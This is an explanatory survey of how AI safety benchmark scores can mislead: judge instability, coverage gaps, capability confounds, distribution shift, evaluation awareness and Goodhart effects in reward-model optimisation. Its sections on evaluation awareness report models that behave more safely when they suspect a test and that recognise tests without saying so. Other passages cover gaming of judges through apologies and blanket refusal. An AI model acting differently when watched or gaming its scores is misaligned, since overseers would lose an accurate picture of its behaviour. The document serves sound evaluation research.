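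In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026; first released in May) tested whether a judge can distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning. The judge received records of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) along with a written safety policy, and decided whether each agent had acted safely. The researchers reworded the policy in ways that three annotators agreed preserved its meaning, and counted how many verdicts flipped. They subtracted the flip rate on identical reruns, because verdicts sometimes flip even when the text is unchanged. For comparison, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

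| Judge | Flips on identical reruns | Extra flips after equivalent rewording | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The extra flips are averages over three kinds of rewriting. The largest single effect was 10.4%, from changing the policy's sentence structure with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. For DeepSeek V3.2, the largest effect was 9.1%, from moving the policy's exceptions to the beginning. The change from strict to lenient flipped several times as many verdicts as any rewording, and all but one of those flips went from unsafe to safe. The judges evidently do follow the policy's meaning, with some added error from its phrasing. These results don't support the conclusion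 by Weng and colleagues that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength".

The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers added in a revision, showed no extra flips. They still rate it "fragile", mainly because 31% of its flips were on clear-cut cases after an equivalent rewording. But that figure isn't adjusted for reruns, and a judge that flips 6.3% of its verdicts on identical text will produce some of those flips even if the rewording has no effect.

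Flipped verdicts partly cancel in the average, as flips in a model's own answers do, so they distort it most when they go mostly in one direction. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. A developer who added such details between evaluations in March and June could accidentally raise the measured harmful-response rate.

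### Why repeatability is not correctness

Some benchmark developers report that their judges are very stable. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three-turn conversations about images, with GPT-5 mini rating the safety and helpfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. When GPT-5 mini rated the same answers three times, the standard deviation of a model's average rating was never above 0.066 points.

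This doesn't contradict the results on wording, because the researchers gave the same judge the same instructions each time. A judge's results can vary little between reruns and still have a large constant error. In the running example, the March judge could give 4% and the June judge 7% on every rerun, although the true rate is 3%.

Checking whether a judge is correct requires a different source of information, such as human ratings. Liu and colleagues compared their judge with people on 50 answers. For GPT-4.1, the judge's average safety ratings were 2.77 and 3.01 in the benchmark's two kinds of conversation, and the human averages were 2.81 and 3.00. The close match is encouraging, but the sample is small, and matching averages can hide disagreement about individual answers. If the judge gave one answer a 5 and another a 1, and people rated them the other way round, the averages would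 be identical.

Taking a majority vote of several judges doesn't solve the problem either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, for some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Requests that the test leaves out

A perfect judge can only mark the answers that it receives. Suppose that a test covers four fifths of the harmful requests that a model gets in real use, and that the model's harmful-response rate on those is 4%. If its rate on the untested fifth is 19%, its rate overall is

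0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.19 = 7%.

The test would report 4% however many requests of the familiar kinds the evaluator added.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with requests written in advance. Another 33 search for new ways of triggering known risks, and only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated. About two thirds of the benchmarks (68%) consist of single exchanges, although people often use chatbots for longer conversations. Only about a third state which risks they cover and which they leave out. The researchers describe their counts as indicative trends, but even large counting errors would not remove the imbalance.

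MTMCS-Bench was designed to fill one of these gaps. In half of its unsafe conversations, the first two questions are harmless and the third reveals a harmful purpose, but only when read with the first two. In the other half, the user states a harmful purpose at the start and then asks questions that look innocent. A test that sent each later question separately could not show whether the model had kept track of the user's purpose.

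Language coverage is another common gap in tests. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. On average, attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English, 43.9% in German and 48.3% in Spanish. An English-only test would have missed these differences, though language may not be their only cause because the requests also differed by country. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) also reports that some models score worse in other languages. The largest drop, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

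### Scores that track capability

Even if a test covers the right cases and has an accurate judge, its score can depend on something other than the intended property. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for this problem in tests that developers use as evidence of safety. They ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means that both scores put the models in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

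Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability. For TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the figure was 0.81. A developer could therefore expect better scores on both just by training a more capable model. Other tests showed the opposite pattern, including one for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's opinion, where the correlation was −0.67 and more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of a model's knowledge of good behaviour track capability more closely than tests of the behaviour itself, though they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

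Later studies mostly fit this pattern. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions when they have tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. In *XL-SafetyBench*, attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on a knowledge test in the same language, with a correlation of −0.47. But the correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, so a model that was unusually knowledgeable in a language, relative to both averages, was no safer in it.

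The choice of scoring rule can create or remove a correlation between safety scores and capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, in which models read 571 records of agents at work and say which are unsafe. Across 20 models, average accuracy on the safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU. This correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models, which shows how unreliable such figures are in small samples.

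R-Judge's usual score, F1, has a stranger property. It is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. A model that called every record unsafe would have a true positive rate of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe records, which is 52.7%. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69.

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored did worse than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

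A safety score can correlate highly with capability and still be accurate. More capable models may really cause fewer accidents, and the companies that build them may also spend more on safety training. But the score can mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether a model has become less willing to do harm, if it also depends on whether the model is able to do harm.

AgentHarm tests agents on harmful tasks with several steps. Wang and colleagues used a version of its score that measures how much of each task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for safety. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models tested, was the safest by this measure. The same model called 96% of the safe records in R-Judge unsafe. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it couldn't finish the tasks, but the score doesn't separate failure from refusal.

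Greater capability alone could also produce the change in the running example. Suppose both versions attempt 10% of harmful tasks, but the March version completes 40% of those and the June version completes 70%. The score rises from 4% to 7% with no change in willingness. The rise is proxy error if the target is willingness, but real if the target is the harm that the model could do in real use.

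### Refusals and filters

Most safety tests count a refusal as the safe answer to a harmful question, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), though newer work also considers whether the answer is helpful. Refusals are a convenient proxy because they are easy to recognise, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and a judge can mistake an answer that only sounds like a refusal for a real one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If judges favour apologetic answers, a developer could lower the measured rate of harm by making the model apologise more, without making its answers safer.

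Testing harmless requests as well helps expose a model that simply refuses a lot. MTMCS-Bench pairs each unsafe conversation with a similar safe one and rates helpfulness on the safe one. In conversations where the unsafe version begins with a harmful purpose, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 3.57 for safety and 2.78 for helpfulness, while GPT-4.1 scored 2.85 and 3.65. Qwen's lower helpfulness rating suggests that some of its safety advantage may come from general caution rather than recognising harmful intent.

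Sometimes the score does not reflect the model's behaviour at all. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect safety score of 1.00, but only because the companies' filters blocked the test requests before they reached the models. Those scores may be a fair measure of the service customers use, but they are not evidence of how the models would behave without the filters. A developer who tested one version with filters and the next without them could see the harmful-response rate rise even if the two models were identical.

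## Distribution shift between tests, and between tests and use

Even with an accurate judge and good coverage, a score can change because the cases have changed. The June test may contain more difficult requests than the March test, or real users may make different requests from those in either test. Such a difference is called a *distribution shift*.

### Two kinds of shift

A *mix shift* changes how common each kind of case is, but not how likely each outcome is for a given kind. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a model that predicts an outcome *Y* from an input *X* as a change in the distribution of *X* between two settings, with the probability of each *Y* given *X* staying the same. In a safety test, *X* is the request and *Y* is whether the answer is harmful. If a model handles role-play requests badly and they make up a larger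 share of the June test, its harmful-response rate will go up.

An *outcome shift* changes how a given kind of case turns out. Suppose people use an AI assistant to summarise their email. Between March and June, the model and the requests stay the same, but attackers start planting instructions in the emails. The assistant then leaks private data more often in response to the same requests.

Which kind of shift this is depends on what the evaluator recorded. If the evaluator had recorded which inboxes contained planted instructions, the leak rate for each kind of inbox might have stayed constant, with only the mix of inboxes changing. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) makes a similar point about predictions for asylum seekers and young children. When outcomes vary a lot among people with the same recorded characteristics, something unrecorded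 must affect those outcomes, and it can also change over time.

A new model or a new judge can also change the measured rate for a given request, so the scores alone can't distinguish these causes from an outcome shift. An evaluator who still has the old versions can check them one at a time:

- For a change in the model, run both versions on the same requests, with the same tools and judge.
- For a change in the judge, have both judges mark the same saved answers.
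- For a mix shift, run one version on both sets of requests with one judge. The overall rate will differ, but the rate within each kind of request will not.
- For an outcome shift, run one version on the same requests, first with the March tools and documents and then with the June ones.

These checks can interfere with each other, since new kinds of request may produce answers that the judge handles badly.

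### How the mix moves the score

If an evaluator sorts requests into groups that don't overlap, the overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = sum over groups of (share of the group × harmful-response rate in the group).

In the running example, suppose that there are two groups. Direct requests ask for something harmful outright, and 2% of them draw a harmful answer. Role-framed requests ask the model to answer as a character, and 12% of them do. If the March test was 80% direct and the June test 50%, the expected scores are

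March: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%

June: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%.

The model behaves identically in both months.

A test's mix of languages also affects its average attack success rate. XL-SafetyBench reports rates of 34.5% for English and 48.3% for Spanish. At those rates, a test with 90% English requests and 10% Spanish ones would average 35.9%, and an even split would average 41.4%.

Long conversations are harder to sort into groups because the harm can depend on earlier messages. When conversations get longer, an evaluator who groups cases by the last message will see an outcome shift. Grouping by the whole conversation will show a mix shift instead, which is easier to correct for.

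Tools change the possible consequences of a request. If a user asks for help clearing out old files, a chatbot can only give advice, while an agent with access to the disk can delete the wrong folder. A failure rate that a developer measured before adding a tool is therefore weak evidence about the product afterwards, even if users keep asking for the same things.

Users also adapt to the model. If role-framed requests succeed six times as often as direct ones, people who want harmful answers have a reason to switch, and they can tell others what worked. This alone could shift the mix of requests in real use from 80/20 to 50/50. Logs from before the release would not predict the shift, because users are reacting to the released model.

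### Reweighting to a known pattern of use

A developer that knows the real shares can put them into the formula. If 5% of the relevant requests in use are role-framed, the estimated rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%,

whichever of the two tests supplied the group rates. Equivalently, the developer can give each test answer a weight equal to its group's share in use divided by its share in the test. For the June test, the weights are 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for direct requests and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for role-framed ones. Machine-learning researchers use the same ratio to train a model on one set of data for use on another.

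Reweighting tends to add noise when a group is common in use but rare in the test. Suppose that the real mix is 50/50 and the developer has only the March test, with 160 direct requests and 40 role-framed ones. The standard error of the reweighted rate is

√(0.5² × 0.02 × 0.98/160 + 0.5² × 0.12 × 0.88/40) ≈ 2.6 percentage points.

A fresh test with 100 requests of each kind would have a standard error of 1.8 points.

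The method also assumes that the rate within each group is the same in use as in the test. If the evaluator wrote unusually clever role-framed requests, the 12% rate is too high for ordinary users, and no choice of weights will correct it.

Reweighting fails for a group that the test never sampled, because the weight would require dividing by zero. Bansak and colleagues allow the mix of cases to change in any way, but they require the range of possible cases to stay the same. Without that condition, the data can only bound the overall rate. If 10% of real requests are in a language that the test left out, and the model does harm in 4% of the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.6% (if the model never does harm in that language) to 13.6% (if it always does). Narrowing these bounds requires some test requests in the missing language, or an assumption about how it compares with the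 others.

### Preparing for an unknown shift

Nobody knows exactly what users will ask before a release, so one option is to calculate the worst rate over a set of plausible mixes of requests. If the developer thinks up to 60% of requests could be role-framed, the worst case is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%. If any mix is possible, the worst case is 12%, the rate for role-framed requests.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, turn this calculation round. They fix an unacceptable level of error and look for the smallest shift that would produce it. A larger shift means a more stable model. Here is how that works for two invented models with the same score in March:

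| | Direct | Role-framed | Score at 80/20 | Role-framed share at which the rate reaches 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 12% | 4% | 50% |
| Model B | 3% | 8% | 4% | 80% |

Model B is worse on direct requests, but it can withstand a much larger change in its users' habits.

The method of Blanchet and colleagues allows the cases themselves to change, as well as their shares. It assigns one penalty to giving existing cases more weight and another to altering cases, then finds the combination with the smallest total penalty that reaches the threshold. If the penalty for altering a case is infinite, only the mix can change. They applied the method to predictions of income, health insurance and deaths from COVID-19, where the data are mostly numbers and categories. It is much less clear how large the penalty should be for rewording a request to a chatbot, and the result would depend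 on that choice.

The result is also only informative if the groups correspond to changes that could really happen. If the method can put more weight on any single request, it will select the ones that drew harmful answers. Models A and B would then look equally stable, because both fail on 4% of requests.

Bansak and colleagues object that worst-case methods can be too conservative, because many real changes come from numerous small causes rather than an adversary. This is a good objection for predictions about asylum seekers but a weaker one for safety tests, since some users search for whatever the model handles worst. A developer might reasonably use the expected mix to estimate total harm and the worst case to judge its exposure to attackers.

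### When the model recognises the test

Every test request is sent by an evaluator, unlike real requests. This makes no difference unless the model notices and behaves differently, as it may if it has *evaluation awareness*. In that case, the model itself causes an outcome shift between the test and real use. Reweighting can't remove this shift, because the test contains no real requests.

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 7% of requests when it doesn't suspect a test and 2% when it does. If it recognises 60% of the test requests, its score is

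0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 7% = 4%.

An evaluator who then makes the test perfectly realistic will measure 7%, although the model is the same.

The simplest way to check whether a model is aware of being tested is to read its written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, reported that the rate of stated awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. If the model did no harm whenever it mentioned a test and did harm 7% of the time otherwise, this rise would lower its measured rate of harm from 6.9% to 5.6%. Stated awareness at this level could therefore hide a moderate amount of harm but not most of it, though unstated awareness could hide more.

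Reported rates of stated evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, vary a lot. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rate of 10% to 15% in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites the model's system card for a rise from 20% to 80% during training. Differences between the tests may explain the discrepancy, so it is hard to treat stated awareness as a fixed property of a model.

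*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model had mentioned being tested so often.

A low rate of answers that mention being tested is not reassuring either, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, using a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). In every model, the probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance at some layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.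 According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's Claude Mythos has also behaved as if it knew it was being tested, with no sign of this in its reasoning.

Li and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by directly asking 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 real conversations. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect). Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest.

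This experiment measures whether models can recognise a test when asked to, which is probably an upper limit on how often they do so unprompted. It can't show whether recognising a test changes their behaviour.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes too. One method is to edit the model's written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews two such experiments with different results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The experiments measured different behaviours, so both results could be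 right. Editing the reasoning may also fail to change what the model has already inferred from the prompt.

Another method is *steering*, or altering the model's activations while it runs. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness and placed it in scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this made the model more likely to take misaligned actions in some cases. The internal features involved included ones for "fake or suspicious content", according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This is direct evidence that test scores can overstate a model's safety, but a model that is less suspicious in general might behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests.

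Evaluation awareness does not always make models look safer. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often it fulfilled 200 harmful requests. It fulfilled more of them when steered towards "evaluation" and fewer when steered towards "deployment", by about 7.5 points. Random steering of the same strength had no such effect.

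One explanation is that a model can interpret a test's purpose in different ways. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated cases where Qwen3 32B reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from cases where it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first group. A single rate of awareness would combine two groups that behave in opposite ways, so whether the resulting score was too high or too low would depend on the proportion of each.

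On average, tests seem to overstate how safe models are, at least for open models. According to Bharadwaj, researchers at the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. A correlation between mentioning a test and behaving safely would be weak evidence by itself, because a blatantly dangerous request might prompt both a refusal and a remark that it looks like a test.

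### Awareness or sensitivity to wording

Benchmark questions often have a distinctive format, such as four lettered options, while real users write more loosely. A model or probe that seems to recognise tests may only be detecting this format.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tests its title question on Llama 3.1 8B. A standard probe trained to separate benchmark questions from casual user requests did so almost perfectly. When another model rewrote real requests in benchmark format, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It labelled none of the casually worded test prompts as tests, so it had evidently learned the format.

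Devbunova trained a second probe on all four combinations of format and purpose, so that format no longer indicated purpose. It mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly labelled all the casual test prompts. This suggests that the model represents something beyond format. However, the test prompts and the real requests came from different datasets, so the second probe may have learned differences in subject matter instead. Neither probe labelled any prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests, which is hard to explain if the probes detect evaluation itself.

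Nayan and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' own judgements. When they asked 37 open models to identify tests, the best had an AUROC of 0.714. On prompts that separated format from purpose, the best fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. A probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, even after rewording, but that result came from a dataset whose test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and whose other prompts are real requests. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that surface form alone largely separates the two kinds of prompt.

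Probe scores also depend on the wording used to build the probe. Noël built 36 versions of a probe from different ways of announcing a test or a real conversation and applied them to four sizes of Qwen2.5. Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the models. Depending on the wording, larger models appeared more aware of being tested (a correlation of 0.94 with size) or less aware (−0.82). Four models are few, but the trend for each wording was largely the same on separate halves of the test items, so chance is not the main explanation. Noël criticizes the measuring method and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

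Behaviour also depends on wording. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests with different framings. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better under observation. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it further, to 12.2%. Both framings may simply make the request seem more serious. The result doesn't support the paper's claim that models are at most as safe in use as their benchmark scores suggest, since the models looked safer with the "real" framing than on the benchmark.

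In the experiment's control, which used identical prompts, compliance with harmless requests changed by only 0.14 percentage points on average. The control therefore measures random variation in the test and can't show what an irrelevant extra sentence would do. Adding an academic framing tests this better, and it changed average compliance by only 0.1 points, so added text does not always make models more cautious.

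Evaluators' own instructions may make a model aware that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that this awareness disappeared, even in capable models, when researchers removed system prompt instructions about the model's own thinking.

The objection is strongest against probes and transcript sorting, and weaker against steering experiments in which behaviour changes and random steering has no effect. If tests and real requests differ in wording, and wording changes behaviour, the score will be wrong whether or not the model recognises the test. The remedy does depend on whether it does, because sensitivity to format calls for more varied prompts, whereas a model that looks for signs of a test may find others after the evaluator has removed the obvious ones.

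### Tests built from real use

Some developers try to avoid both problems by taking test cases from real conversations. In a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, the evaluator removes the last answer from a real conversation and has the new model write a replacement. The user's words are authentic, and a random sample of conversations has the same mix of topics, languages and lengths as real use.

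The conversation still contains traces of the model that originally took part. Li and colleagues had six models classify real conversations produced by each of the six, and all of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use. The identity of the original model accounted for about 11% of the variance in the ratings. Replacing the last answer or up to nine messages did not remove this effect. A new model could therefore seem more or less aware of a test depending on which model's conversations the evaluator used. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the tested model's own family, which is difficult if the family is new.

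When evaluators replay a real conversation with a new model, it stops after the model's answer, because the real user never saw that answer and can't reply. The replay therefore misses harm that would develop over several more turns, and any change in the user's approach in response to the new model. In tasks with tools, the evaluator can't safely repeat a real payment or deletion, and a simulated one may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

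When harms are rare, a realistic sample of conversations gives an imprecise estimate of how often they occur. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to a harmful answer, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one. Developers can instead select difficult cases, as OpenAI did for the tests in its GPT-6 Astra card, but the score then no longer reflects the normal mix of conversations. Reweighting can correct for this if the developer has recorded how likely each conversation was to be selected. For example, a developer might test every conversation that an automatic filter flagged and one in 1,000 of the rest, then count each unflagged conversation 1,000 times. A single harmful answer among the unflagged conversations would then have a large effect on the estimate.

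Outside evaluators usually can't do any of this, because they don't have the conversations. Li and colleagues had to collect theirs from public sources, which they acknowledge are unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

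## Effects of training and selecting on a safety score

Chance, a poor judge or a new mix of requests can move a score without anyone intending it. The fourth driver starts with someone who wants a better score. If a developer trains or selects a model on its harmful-response rate, the measured rate will usually fall. The true rate may fall with it, stay where it was, or rise. The *optimisation effect* is the change that this pressure causes in both the proxy and the target. It works through three channels:

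- Training: the developer uses the score, or a model that predicts it, as the signal that the model learns from. This changes how the model behaves everywhere, not just in the test.
- Selection: the developer tests several checkpoints and releases the one with the best score. No model changes, but part of the winner's lead is luck.
- Reuse: many developers report results on the same public test for years. Each of them adapts to it a little, and its requests may end up in training data.

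Two further measurements help tell these apart. Suppose a released model scored 4%. The evaluator first tests it on fresh requests of the same kinds, with the same judge. If the rate is now 7%, selection or reuse probably made the old score too low. If it stays at 4%, the evaluator next uses an *external target measure*, which shares neither the requests nor the judge. For example, experts could read a sample of the model's answers to new requests. If they find a rate of 7%, the model may have learned to satisfy the judge instead of avoiding harm. The judge may also have been missing harmful answers since before training, so the evaluator needs to make the same comparison on the model as it was then.

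### How training moves the target

A simple model of training shows why the target can rise or fall. Before training, the model gives each possible answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*). Training multiplies that probability by exp(β × proxy score of *y*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. β measures how hard the developer optimises. At β = 0 nothing changes, and at a very large β the model nearly always gives the answer with the highest proxy score. This formula is the exact solution to a common training goal that rewards a high proxy score and penalises moving away from the original model, though real training only approximates that solution.

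Write *r* for the proxy score and *f* for any other property of an answer. After training, the average of *f* is

E[*f*] = Σ π₀ *f* exp(β*r*) / Σ π₀ exp(β*r*).

To see how this average changes with β, differentiate the fraction. The top contributes E[*f r*] and the bottom subtracts E[*f*] E[*r*], so

rate of change of E[*f*] = E[*f r*] − E[*f*] E[*r*] = Cov(*f*, *r*),

with all averages taken over the model's answers at the current β. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, states this rule as a lemma. If *f* is the proxy score itself, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, so the average score never falls. If *f* is the target, the covariance can have either sign.

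For example, a model might have three equally likely answers with proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 and target values (higher is safer) of 0, 2 and 1. At β = 1, the weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the average target value is (0 + 2 × 2.72 + 7.39)/11.11 ≈ 1.15.

| β | Average proxy score | Average target value | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 1.10 | −0.07 |
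| 5 | 1.99 | 1.01 | −0.01 |

Early training mostly removes the worst answer, which both the proxy and the target score lowest. After about β = 1, training mostly shifts probability between the other two answers, and the proxy scores the less safe one higher. The target's average then falls back towards 1.00 while the proxy's climbs towards 2. Before training, the two measures had a correlation of 0.5, which might have reassured a developer who checked.

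With target values of 0, 1 and 2 instead, the target would improve throughout, and with 2, 1 and 0 it would get worse from the start. Using the rule to predict the direction for a real model requires measuring the target on that model's answers.

A growing gap between proxy and target does not prove that safety is declining. The gap grows at the rate Var(*r*) − Cov(target, *r*). In the example, this rate starts at 0.33, so the gap starts growing immediately, even though the target is improving at the same rate. Gaikwad derives a lower bound on the gap under pressure, but assumes that the proxy's errors and scores are positively correlated initially.

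### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens, each of which would need different evidence to show.

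*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the score is the target plus random error, a model with an exceptional score is probably both good and lucky. An evaluator can show this by retesting the chosen model and checking that its score falls by about as much as expected from the known noise. A developer who knows the size of the noise can also correct for it in advance by shrinking each score towards the average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this correction makes regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat.

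In the *extremal* variant, the proxy tracks the target in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. For example, ordinary answers with more safety warnings may well be less harmful, but heavy training could produce answers that contain ten warnings followed by complete harmful instructions. Evaluators would look for this by measuring both proxy and target at several levels of optimisation and checking whether the relationship between them changes as the level rises. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a relationship that was always more complicated than people assumed from one that changes beyond some point. The two look alike within the ordinary range, which makes the extremal variant hard to anticipate.

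*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes a thing that correlates with the target but doesn't cause it, for example by training a model to apologise more because judges favour apologetic answers. An experiment can test for this by adding apologies to a fixed set of answers. If the score improves but the answers are no less harmful, the apologies raised the score without improving safety. Changing the metric itself also counts, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who alters students' grades, which doesn't teach them anything.

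The *adversarial* variant requires a second party that has its own goals and responds to the metric. This could be a developer that withholds its bad results, or a model that behaves well only where it expects to be evaluated. Establishing this variant requires evidence that the second party knew about the metric, or could guess it, and acted differently as a result. A high score combined with poor behaviour is not sufficient evidence.

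These four labels are easy to apply too freely because the same symptom, a score that improves while the harm doesn't decrease, fits all of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, makes this point about language models and calls the four categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses".

The damage from heavy optimisation depends partly on how large the proxy's rare errors are. Suppose a judge is accurate except for a fault that adds a random bonus of between 10 and 1,000 points to one answer in 1,000. Real differences in quality amount to a few points. The top-scoring of 10 answers will be a good one 99% of the time. Among 10,000 answers, about ten will get the bonus, and the one with the largest bonus will score highest. Its true quality will be about average, so the larger search loses the gain from choosing among 10. If the fault mostly affects harmful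 answers, the top-scoring answer will be worse than average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when too much optimisation is useless for the target and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds, from earlier work, that the tail of the target matters too, since an occasional huge error does less damage if the target also takes huge values. Neither tail can be estimated from an ordinary validation sample of a few hundred answers, because the extreme values are too rare to appear in it.

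### Experiments on over-optimisation

The classic measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studied *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers train chat models to score well with these reward models. Collecting human opinions at every stage of that training would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

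They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. *Reinforcement learning* changes the model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. To measure how far each method had gone, they used the *KL divergence*, a statistical measure of how much the optimised model's answers differ from the original model's. For best-of-n it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

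best-of-n: *d*(*a* − *b d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the proxy. As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then declined. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000.

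Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Optimising a larger language model raised the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Penalising that distance had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

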